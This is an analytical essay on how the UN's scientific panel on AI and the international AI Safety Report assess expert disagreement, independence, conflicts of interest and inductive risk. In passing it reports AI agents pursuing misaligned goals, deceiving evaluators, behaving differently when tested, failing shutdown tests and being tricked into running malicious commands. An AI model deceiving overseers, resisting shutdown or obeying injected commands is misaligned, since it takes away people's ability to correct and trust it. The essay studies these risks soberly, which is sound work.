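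The members have had to improvise. They elected their Co-Chairs, formed working groups and wrote the Preliminary Report with help from three editors at United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from across the UN system. The editors answer to the Panel on substance. The members describe the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests most outside scrutiny is still to come.

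Thematic briefs get less scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief, on AI agents and loss of control, as an "advance unedited version". It promised to post updates at the same address and list the earlier versions beneath them. This is a reasonable way to publish quickly, because readers can see what the members changed. However, the Panel timed the brief for the week when world leaders gather at the General Assembly, and those who read it then are unlikely to read the updates.

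This is more awkward because the Panel used its quickest and least reviewed format for the question on which AI experts perhaps disagree most.

### A test: how likely is severe loss of control?

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Nobody has observed its severe form, which some researchers think could end in human extinction, so experts have to estimate its probability from laboratory experiments, smaller incidents and arguments about future systems.

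The 2025 Safety Report reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity" (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*). The Panel's September 2026 brief also reported disagreement. In a passage quoted in Tucker and colleagues' article, it said that some experts consider outcomes such as human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the likelihood.

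There is no scientific consensus here on the probability. It is also unclear whether there is a majority view, since "some" and "others" could be 5% and 95% of the field or an even split. The members agreed instead on a description of the disagreement.

Any single number would probably rate as limited evidence with low agreement on the IPCC's confidence scale, and an IPCC author would probably decline to give a likelihood. Averaging the experts' guesses would not help, because if half say 1% and half say 50%, the average is 25.5%, which none of them believes.

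The interim Safety Report more usefully traces differing views on such risks to differing expectations about what steps society will take to limit them, how well those steps will work, and how quickly capabilities will advance. Part of the apparent scientific dispute about AI is therefore political. For example, two researchers might interpret every study of today's models the same way and still give very different odds because one of them expects governments to regulate in time.

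Climate scientists have the same difficulty, since future warming depends on how much people choose to emit. The IPCC therefore estimates warming separately for several emissions scenarios, without predicting which one governments will follow. AI assessors could likewise estimate how likely loss of control would be if developers kept today's safeguards, and how likely it would be if they adopted specific stronger ones. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) goes some way towards this, using scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show policymakers a range of possible outcomes.

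*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that existing work on catastrophic AI risk usually handles disagreement through narrative or scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities. This makes the work hard to use for decisions such as which safeguard to fund first. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. The method depends on a fairly complete list of the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system that works in open-ended settings.

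Even an incomplete breakdown would be more informative than "some experts". In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio lists three conditions that could together cause people to lose control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said that all three had come together in a real system in the summer of 2026. Experts may agree on much of what those agents did and disagree mainly about whether a much more capable system would escape people's control permanently. If so, the Panel could have reported high confidence in its account of what the agents did and low confidence in any estimate of the risk of permanent escape. The members separated what the incident shows from what might happen in the future, and they neither predicted severe loss of control nor treated their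 uncertainty as reassurance, but they gave no measure of how far they agreed with one another.

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel only appears neutral here. They argue that saying no reliable estimate exists helps to justify concern about a scientifically contested catastrophe, when ordinary corporate liability would be reason enough to act. They may be right about liability, but it is hard to see what else the Panel could honestly have written about the probability. Leaving the question out would have implied that the risk was negligible, which many experts dispute.

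### Speed and scrutiny

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for assessing AI. If the software tasks that AI agents can complete keep doubling in length every four to seven months, as in the study that the Panel cites, they will become 1.3 to 1.7 times longer in three months, the time the Panel took to write its Preliminary Report. They will become three to eight times longer in a year, which is about how long an edition of the Safety Report takes. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would multiply their length more than a thousandfold. The trend can't be trusted that far ahead, but a report on AI agents that took six years would clearly describe systems no longer in use.

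Oweke defends the long cycles because they allow extensive review of drafts, so that the final reports stand up to scrutiny. They mostly do, but a long review prevents errors only if authors act on the comments. In 2007 the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which came from a campaign group's report and had no proper scientific basis. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not fix it, and the IPCC admitted the mistake only in 2010. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's whole process.

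Governments can also prolong an already slow procedure. They disagree over when the next IPCC assessment should appear. The European Union, small island states and many others want the main reports ready for 2028, when governments will take stock of their progress under the Paris climate agreement for the second time. Saudi Arabia, India, China and some others have resisted that date, arguing that a rushed schedule would leave less time for review and make it harder for researchers from developing countries to take part. IPCC meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima in 2024 and 2025 all ended without a timetable.

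The objection about developing countries has some merit, since their delegations are small and their researchers often have less time and money for unpaid IPCC work. But because the IPCC decides by consensus, a minority of governments can keep the old schedule from being replaced by continuing to disagree, and the 2028 review may go ahead without the new science. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, blames the politicisation of climate change for making the IPCC's approval procedures increasingly difficult.

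Neither AI body can get stuck in this way, because no government has to approve its text or its publication date. The Safety Report's combination of full editions and key updates seems the better compromise for now. The slower full editions go through several groups of reviewers, and the quicker updates cover a few recent developments. The Panel has the same two formats, but it wrote its main report almost as fast as a brief. Its first full annual report, due before the New York Dialogue in May 2027, should show whether ten months is enough time for outside review.

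### Whether consensus hides dissent

Tucker and colleagues complain in their July critique that the Panel presented a "smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate is also to document disagreements. They consider disagreement normal among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions, and think much of an independent panel's value lies in making it visible. They ask the Panel to use calibrated language and to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to experts' feedback. They slightly overstate the disclaimer by quoting it as "no member endorses every point", since the members wrote only that nobody is expected to endorse every point.

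When experts can agree only on the milder outcomes, the agreed range can make the future look safer than any of them believes it to be. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because the IPCC thought that the published research gave it no basis for an estimate. The IPCC said this openly in the summary, but an engineer who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would still have built a sea wall without allowing for the most dangerous part of the problem.

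The usual reply is that assessors can report disagreement as a finding, and both AI bodies do. The Panel's list of evidence gaps, for example, explains why productivity forecasts diverge. This answers only part of the complaint, because the list covers disagreement and gaps in the published research, while Tucker and colleagues are also asking about disagreement among the members. A reader can learn that economists differ over productivity, but not whether the Panel's members differed over how prominently to present catastrophic risks.

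IPCC authors aim for reasoned agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. If they cannot agree, Bommasani explains, they can describe alternative interpretations in the text and use calibrated terms to show how uncertain they are. Outsiders can see who objected to what in the published review comments.

Publishing dissent also has drawbacks. A member from a country with an intolerant government may speak more freely in a closed meeting than in a signed minority statement. Journalists may give one dissenter as much space as the 39 colleagues who disagree, and a minister who prefers not to act can quote the dissenter. The Panel could avoid most of these problems by reporting, without names, how many of the 40 members accepted each main finding and the main reason the others gave for not accepting it. This would take a page or two, and readers could then tell a finding with 39 supporters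 from one with 25.

### The proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani thinks AI needs a separate process for forming scientific consensus. He divides the work behind good policy into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming consensus. Universities and companies generate evidence, and the Safety Report synthesises it better than anything else available. When he wrote, he knew of no established process for forming consensus. He does not want the Safety Report's team to take this on, because writing the report already occupies more than a hundred people for many months. He would rather they describe whatever consensus other researchers reach.

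Bommasani proposes NeurIPS as the venue for a consensus process because so many AI researchers already go there. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and the 2025 conference received over 25,000 submissions. The summits seem to him unsuitable because they are too closely tied to international politics. A consensus process needs legitimacy, by which he means that the participants are experts and other experts can easily join. It also needs credibility, which means outsiders can see that the agreement is based on evidence and was not coerced. He suggests that the conference start with small pilots that allow for debate and uncertainty. Bommasani was in the writing group for the Safety Report, the alternative to this process, in both 2024 and 2026.

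The conference's size is an advantage over a panel of 40. If several thousand researchers gave their probabilities for severe loss of control and their reasons, the Panel could report the distribution of their estimates instead of writing "some experts". But AI companies employ many NeurIPS attendees, help fund the conference and have researchers among its leaders. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference could manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, since a reviewer with a conflict can pass one paper to someone else, while a company's employees have an interest in nearly every question about AI policy.

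NeurIPS is also a conference of AI researchers. They are the right people to ask whether a training method makes agents deceptive, but they have no special authority on employment, child development or international law, which take up much of the Panel's report. Their consensus would therefore cover only some of the questions that governments have put to the Panel.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the Panel existed. In a footnote, he doubted that it was safe to rely on the Panel, because its function was unclear and President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardized its role. He also warned that parallel efforts can damage consensus-building, because each may produce its own version of what experts agree on. The Panel has since begun work. A process at NeurIPS would now be most useful if it gave the Panel and the Safety Report measurements of expert opinion, which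 neither has collected.

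## Independence from governments and companies

A government has reason to ask who employs the Panel's members, who pays for their meetings and where their evidence comes from, even if it knows how many of them accept each finding. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel was independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself", according to the United Nations transcript. A body can be independent of governments, companies, funders or the UN without being independent of the others. A professor with no ties to industry, for example, may depend on a government grant.

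### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Assessment bodies seek independence mainly so that people will trust and use their findings. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) identify three qualities that information needs before decision-makers will act on it. Information is credible if its audience thinks it meets scientific and technical standards, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took account of their values and circumstances. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time.

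These are all perceptions, so two audiences can judge the same work differently. In the team's example from the US Great Plains, state officials trust a survey of the local aquifer because good geologists wrote it and their peers reviewed it, but landowners distrust it because they think the geologists do not know the local conditions.

The team also studied El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries, and concluded that an assessment needs a minimum level of each of the three qualities, because a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for instance, because its scientists had asked questions that mattered little to the parties to the biodiversity treaty. The group's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that efforts to use science in policy work better when they strengthen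 all three qualities together.

It is difficult for an assessment to be credible, relevant and fair at once, because raising one quality can lower another. Scientists who keep officials out of the drafting look more credible, but they may answer questions that governments aren't asking. If officials choose the questions, the report becomes more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the answers. Inviting more groups to take part can make the process fairer but raise the same suspicion.

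Dividing the work sometimes avoids the conflict. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of the aquifer, and scientists built the model and had it peer-reviewed. But Cash and colleagues found no general formula for striking the balance.

### The members and their employers

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 requires candidates for the Panel to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them while they serve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, only encouraged disclosure and set no such limits. Governments therefore made the rules stricter during negotiations, but they also dropped the draft's mention of "potential and perceived" conflicts.

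More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, or about 65 for each place, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies (ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed the candidates before he recommended 40. The list has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. The FAQ gives the selection criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them against one another.

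Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The United Nations press release for the Preliminary Report went further, calling the members "independent of any government, company or institution". This may describe how they are supposed to work on the Panel, but it does not describe their careers. Four have their main jobs at large US technology companies, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows:

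- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

All four appointments comply with the limits. The four members work for different companies, and the two American places went to university professors instead. The limits prevent any one company from dominating the Panel but still allow one country's technology industry to employ a tenth of its members.

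Other members have ties to companies or governments. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before moving to a research laboratory. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank.

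Excluding everyone with such ties would probably make the Panel worse. Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, and a panel without industry researchers could easily misjudge how developers work. It would be better to publish the ties and have members step aside when a conflict is direct. But the Panel had published no declarations of interest when Tucker and colleagues wrote their critique in July. They ask for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They do not regard the lack of published declarations as evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

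Other scientific bodies vary in how much they disclose. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The European Commission publishes declarations from the 60 experts who advise it under the AI Act, most of whom are academics. Bengio is one of them, so his declaration to the Commission is public, although the one he made to the UN is not.

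### Money and the UN secretariat

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Donors may include states, foundations and the private sector, as long as the contributions are public. The resolution therefore allows an AI developer to pay for part of the Panel's work.

The donors to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Panel's Preliminary Report acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Tucker and colleagues object that the report does not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. They also find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms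 depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They would prefer a pooled fund, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular piece of work.

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot determine whether anyone did without the funding amounts, the conditions attached and the members' declarations. Funding does not always prevent criticism. Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the July critique and disclosed the grant beneath it.

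Governments also wanted to keep the Panel at a distance from the UN. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. States therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They also did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on many UN agencies.

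The office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat also reviewed the candidates, as did ITU and UNESCO, which provide staff for the secretariat. The Panel has some protection because the UN does not review or approve its findings. But the UN says the secretariat's role includes "substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is more than governments seem to have intended.

ITU's AI for Good Global Commission brings chief executives together with heads of state, as Tanner and colleagues note. Common Dreams, citing Axios, lists Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as a co-chair, and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic as members. The commission is separate from the Panel, and it lets technology executives put their views to governments directly, even if the Panel carefully guards its own independence from companies.

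### Evidence that only developers have

The Panel would depend on companies for evidence even if none of its members worked for them. Developers know much more about their models than assessors do, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model failed in internal tests and what its unreleased models can do. Assessors have to rely on what the developer has published and what outsiders have found out.

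A developer can mislead scientific assessors without publishing anything false. For example, if a model fails five of 20 tests of whether it obeys an instruction to shut down, and the developer publishes only the other 15, even an assessor with no conflicts of interest will see only evidence that the model obeys. The developer also chooses when to publish and whether outsiders can repeat the tests on the same version of the model.

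Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected developers to play down the risks of their systems, for commercial and geopolitical reasons. But a developer may also exaggerate a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, to impress customers and investors. Assessors therefore cannot correct for developers' bias by assuming that the risks are always greater than developers say.

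The Preliminary Report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities is a possible example. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the box's claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model, to two of Anthropic's own web pages and a Mozilla blog post. Mozilla participated in Glasswing, an Anthropic project announced on one of those pages. The blogger calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents. The claims may still be true, but none of the three sources is disinterested.

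Tucker and colleagues make the same complaint about the whole report. The Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them without explaining how it corrects for this. It could at least label each important finding according to whether the evidence came from the developer, a partner or an independent evaluator. Outsiders would still need access to the models and records to produce the missing evidence.

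Most governments are in a weaker position than the Panel. Maria Ressa told the Assembly in June that developing countries know this problem best, because they rely on AI they "did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control". She said this was why independence had been so contentious when governments negotiated the resolution.

### How much say states should have

In those negotiations, developing countries asked for a greater role in nominating experts and a limited link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Oweke, who spoke for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed on protecting the Panel from big technology companies. The final resolution required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to states' nominations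 and the Assembly to appoint the members, but it gave governments no part in running the Panel.

The developing countries had a reasonable case for giving governments a channel to the experts. A government with few AI researchers and no frontier developer has few other ways to get international experts to study its problems. Participants from developing countries complained that the early IPCC lacked their scientists and perspectives. But governments that want to suppress a finding on surveillance or censorship could also use the channel. Richer states would lose less if it were closed, since many can consult AI institutes and companies at home.

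The United States raised a more basic objection. The General Assembly had passed the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but when it met to appoint the members on 12 February 2026, the US delegation asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

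The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, appealed to national sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She thought the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and was concerned about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members. It preferred to work with like-minded countries.

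Other delegations replied mainly about who should take part in governing AI. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and wanted developing countries to have a fair say in AI governance. Spain argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. Mexico praised the list as balanced and the selection as diligent. The United Kingdom voted in favour but told the members that trust in their independence was essential, and urged them to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements.

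The Panel cannot set or even recommend rules, so the US charge of regulation does not fit it. The concern about influence is stronger, because the Panel's reports inform a Dialogue whose Co-Chairs must seek common understandings among governments, and those understandings could shape later rules. At the same meeting, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", but it did so openly, and it has the same number of nationals on the Panel as the United States. The complaint about the selection is partly justified because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, although the UN published its criteria.

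Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, Neznamov, whose links to Russian institutions and post at a state-owned bank raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". Published declarations and recusals could have dealt with this objection, but they would have done little about the US objection, which was mostly about whether the UN should have such a body at all.

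### Does more independence make findings more trusted?

Governments help define the IPCC's questions, nominate its experts and approve its summaries, yet it is still the body that people in other fields want to copy. It therefore seems to be a counterexample to the common assumption that the more independent an assessment body is, the more its audience will trust its findings. That assumption combines several claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

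Formal independence only partly frees experts from outside influence. No government can edit the Panel's text, but members still work for other employers, the secretariat needs donors, and developers control much of the evidence.

The case for independence also assumes that experts who are free from influence reach more accurate findings. The IPCC offers some support for this. Jackson and colleagues describe it as vulnerable to governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and say that it has historically understated the pace of climate change. But government influence may not fully explain the understatement. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so delegates should take the Preliminary Report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". By her account, the report was cautious even though no government had a say over its text.

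The audience must also be able to see that the experts are independent. Cash and colleagues point out that officials can seldom check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how they worked and whether the organisation has been right before. Independence therefore adds little trust if nobody can check it, so the unpublished declarations are a bigger problem for the Panel than the four company employees.

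The claim that audiences care more about the experts' independence than about their own part in the process is the weakest, because it is often untrue of governments. Bommasani thinks the IPCC's credibility begins with involving governments deeply in choosing the experts and the scope, while protecting the scientists' independence. However, taking part does not guarantee support. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, although the country had approved its summaries for decades.

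The assumption holds up best for independence from companies, which governments on both sides of the negotiations wanted. Independence from governments probably makes the Panel more credible to scientists and campaigners but less legitimate to some of the ministries that are supposed to use its reports. The Panel could recover some of that legitimacy by letting governments propose questions and comment on drafts, and by publishing its replies, without giving governments power over the text. The Safety Report's team already takes comments from government nominees on this basis.

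### Regional balance

The Assembly also asked for geographic balance, which could improve the science, make governments more willing to accept it, or both. Cash and colleagues found examples of both effects in climate forecasting. In the Pacific, a forecasting centre used data from local managers to predict how an El Niño would affect particular islands and streams. The data made the forecasts more specific, and people believed them partly because they recognised the places. In southern Africa, an institute based in New York struggled as a foreign organisation, and farmers often received forecasts late or did not know how to interpret them.

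In AI, the scientific benefit of including experts from different countries depends on the question. Developers train and optimise current models for only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded an African language-technology network, and Leslie Teo, who leads the development of a large Southeast Asian language model, may notice gaps in the evidence that their colleagues would miss. Nationality seems less likely to affect a judgement about whether AI agents behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

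Ressa said that members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines. Perhaps the evidence looks much the same from every country, but the members may also have more in common than their nationalities suggest. The Egyptian member works at ETH Zürich, the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, the Senegalese and the Latvian at Princeton, and the Nigerian at a Canadian university. They may know their home countries very well, but the Panel's research environments are less varied than its nationalities.

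There is clearer evidence that balance helps with acceptance. In June, before the Panel had published any findings, Uruguay's representative thanked it for being "such an impartial panel". This goodwill has not yet been seriously tested, because governments already agreed with the finding on capacity that they took up in Geneva.

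## The line between scientific evidence and political decisions

Both AI bodies aim to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. A statement is policy-relevant if it bears on a choice that governments face, and non-prescriptive if a government can accept it without accepting a view about what to do. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives a democratic reason for this restraint: legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals.

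The IPCC began with a less strict aim. Its 1988 founding mandate, which Bommasani quotes, asked for "a comprehensive review and recommendations" on climate change, including possible ways to respond to it.

### Four kinds of statement

A finding states what is the case or what probably will be. A conditional has the form "if the aim is X, Y helps" and leaves the choice of aim to the reader. A list of options sets out what a government could do, ideally with the effects of each option, and does not rank them. A recommendation states what a government should do. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains examples of all four.

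| Kind of statement | Example from the Preliminary Report | What a reader has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts | The evidence |
| Conditional | Better access to compute would reduce the dependency of countries that lag behind | Evidence that the measure works |
| List of options | A comparison of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Evidence about each option, and that the list is reasonably complete |
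| Recommendation | "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | The evidence, the aim, and that the aim is worth the cost |

Many sentences are harder to classify as evidence or political judgment, because words such as "needed" and "critical" can leave an aim unstated. When the Panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" to include more of the world's languages in AI, a finance minister may fairly ask what the investment is needed for and what would lose funding as a result. Stating the aim usually turns such a sentence into a conditional claim about what achieving that aim would require.

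The Panel's boldest sentence, that agentic AI "is a step change that demands action", combines a finding with a recommendation. The finding is that institutions built to oversee static models do not fit agents, which can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". A government could accept this and still decide that the benefits of agents justify waiting. The words "demands action" rule that out, although they do not specify who should act or how. More specifically, the Panel writes that evaluation standards should mature alongside deployment rather than after it, and that liability rules need to account for who controls an agent. It could have made the second point conditional by writing that if governments want somebody to be answerable when an agent causes damage, their liability rules must cover actions that no person approved. Most governments probably want that, but this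 wording would leave the choice to them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between frontier developers, governments and scientists. The Panel names existing venues, from the AI summits to standards bodies, but it finds fault with all of them and calls only the UN platform promising, without evidence that it would work better. The Panel is itself a UN body, and the United States objects to the UN taking on this kind of role. A neutral comparison would give the strengths and weaknesses of every venue, including the UN's universal membership and a summit host's ability to press a few companies for promises.

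The Panel warns that banning minors from generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care, and would not protect adults. Both points may be true, but they are not enough to decide whether to adopt a ban, because the Panel does not estimate how much harm to children a ban would prevent.

The Panel also writes that "most instruments needed already exist" for governing AI, and that the open question is how to apply them. This looks like a finding, but it depends on a judgement that the Panel has not supported. Nobody can know that the right instruments exist without knowing which ones work, and the Panel reports elsewhere that the evidence on this is thin.

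Bengio told delegates in Geneva that the report contained no specific policy recommendations. This is roughly right if the emphasis is on "specific", since the Panel names no law, deadline or ministry. But the report still makes vague recommendations, which are harder to test than precise ones and give governments that dislike the advice an excuse to dismiss the findings. The interim Safety Report of 2024 separated evidence from political decisions more clearly. Bengio and his team described technical methods that "developers can employ and regulators can require", wording that left the decision to regulators, and added that all of the methods had limitations.

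### Inductive risk

An editor could delete every recommendation from the Panel's report, or turn it into a conditional. Some philosophers think that the remaining findings would still depend on values. Their argument concerns inductive risk, which is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version:

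1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would want much stronger evidence for the first, because people could die if it were false.

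Rudner thought easier arguments for the same conclusion were too weak. For example, scientists use values to choose which problems to study, but his opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts. The Panel can give the same reply when critics ask why it picked AI agents for its first brief, since the choice of topic may be political without making the findings political. Rudner's own argument is more troubling because it applies to the findings themselves.

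A little arithmetic shows how the costs of error set the standard of proof. Suppose that a panel must either assert that an AI system is hazardous or decline to, and that the probability of a hazard is p. A false alarm costs A, a missed hazard costs M, and a correct statement costs nothing. If the panel asserts the hazard, its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it declines, its expected cost is p × M. Asserting the hazard is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as:

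p > A / (A + M)

If missing a real hazard is as harmful as raising a false alarm, a panel should assert a hazard only when its probability exceeds 50%, so it should not assert one with a probability of 20%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and the panel should assert the same hazard. Two panels that weigh these errors differently could therefore agree on all the evidence and publish opposite findings.

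Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that values also enter research long before anyone writes a conclusion. She says scientists can make harmful mistakes when they choose a method, record the data or interpret them. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare tumours in dosed and undosed animals, and they must choose how large a difference to count as a real effect.

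Suppose that 5 of 50 untreated rats and 13 of 50 dosed rats develop tumours. This difference passes a lenient test of statistical significance (the 10% level) but fails a strict one (the 1% level). A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Only a better experiment, such as one with more rats, can reduce both. False alarms burden industry with needless rules, and misses expose the public to a poison.

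Douglas argues that values should affect only how much evidence a scientist asks for, and should not count as evidence themselves. How terrible a hazard would be, or how expensive it would be to regulate, does not change how probable it is.

Evaluators of AI systems make similar choices. If an agent reports a task as complete after skipping a step, for instance, the person reading the transcript has to record either an attempt to deceive or an error. A reader who requires stronger evidence before recording deception will accuse fewer honest systems but miss more deceptive ones. When the Panel reports that researchers increasingly observe deception in practice, it relies on counts that others produced this way. Assessors who review published studies can't remove those judgements, but they could ask how the counts would change if evaluators required more or less evidence.

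### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should report how probable each hypothesis is, so that each decision-maker can judge how serious the possible errors would be.

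His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would be too strict for the monkey. If the scientist states a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can both use it.

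Giving probabilities and letting each government set its own threshold for action suits a Panel that reports to 193 states. A country with a frontier developer may lose a lot of income from a false alarm, while a country that only buys AI services may lose little. At a probability of 20%, a government with a threshold of 10% would act and one with a threshold of 50% would not, and neither would have to accept the Panel's view of what matters.

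Rudner had already considered this reply in 1953. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must have decided that the evidence for this figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and granted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

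The dispute has continued. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but argues that his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing public decisions from private ones.

Rudner's rejoinder matters more in practice when the probability is more uncertain. If careful researchers would put the probability between 18% and 22%, a government with a threshold of 10% or 50% will make the same decision whichever figure they report. For severe loss of control, however, experts' estimates are far apart and the Panel has said that no reliable one exists, so the figure it chose to report could determine whether a government's threshold is met. Jeffrey's solution therefore works worst for loss of control,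 the risk for which governments would most like a number.

### Hedged claims

Betz agrees with Jeffrey that scientists need not declare a disputed hypothesis true or false, but he does not think they have to give a probability either. They can report a range, or state only that an outcome is possible given what they know. They can also include an assumption in the claim, as in "if we accept this error rate, we find that...". Betz thinks the hedged claim should be as secure as facts that officials already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic. If it isn't, the scientist should weaken it further, and in the extreme case admit ignorance.

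His model is a guidance note that the IPCC gave its authors in 2010. It goes beyond the confidence scales by distinguishing six states of knowledge and matching each to a suitable kind of statement. In the lowest state, scientists hardly understand the process and should say so. In the next five, they can give, respectively, the direction of change, an order of magnitude, a range, a likelihood, and a full probability distribution. Much of what researchers know about loss of control would belong in the lower states, and the Panel followed the same principle when it declined to estimate the likelihood.

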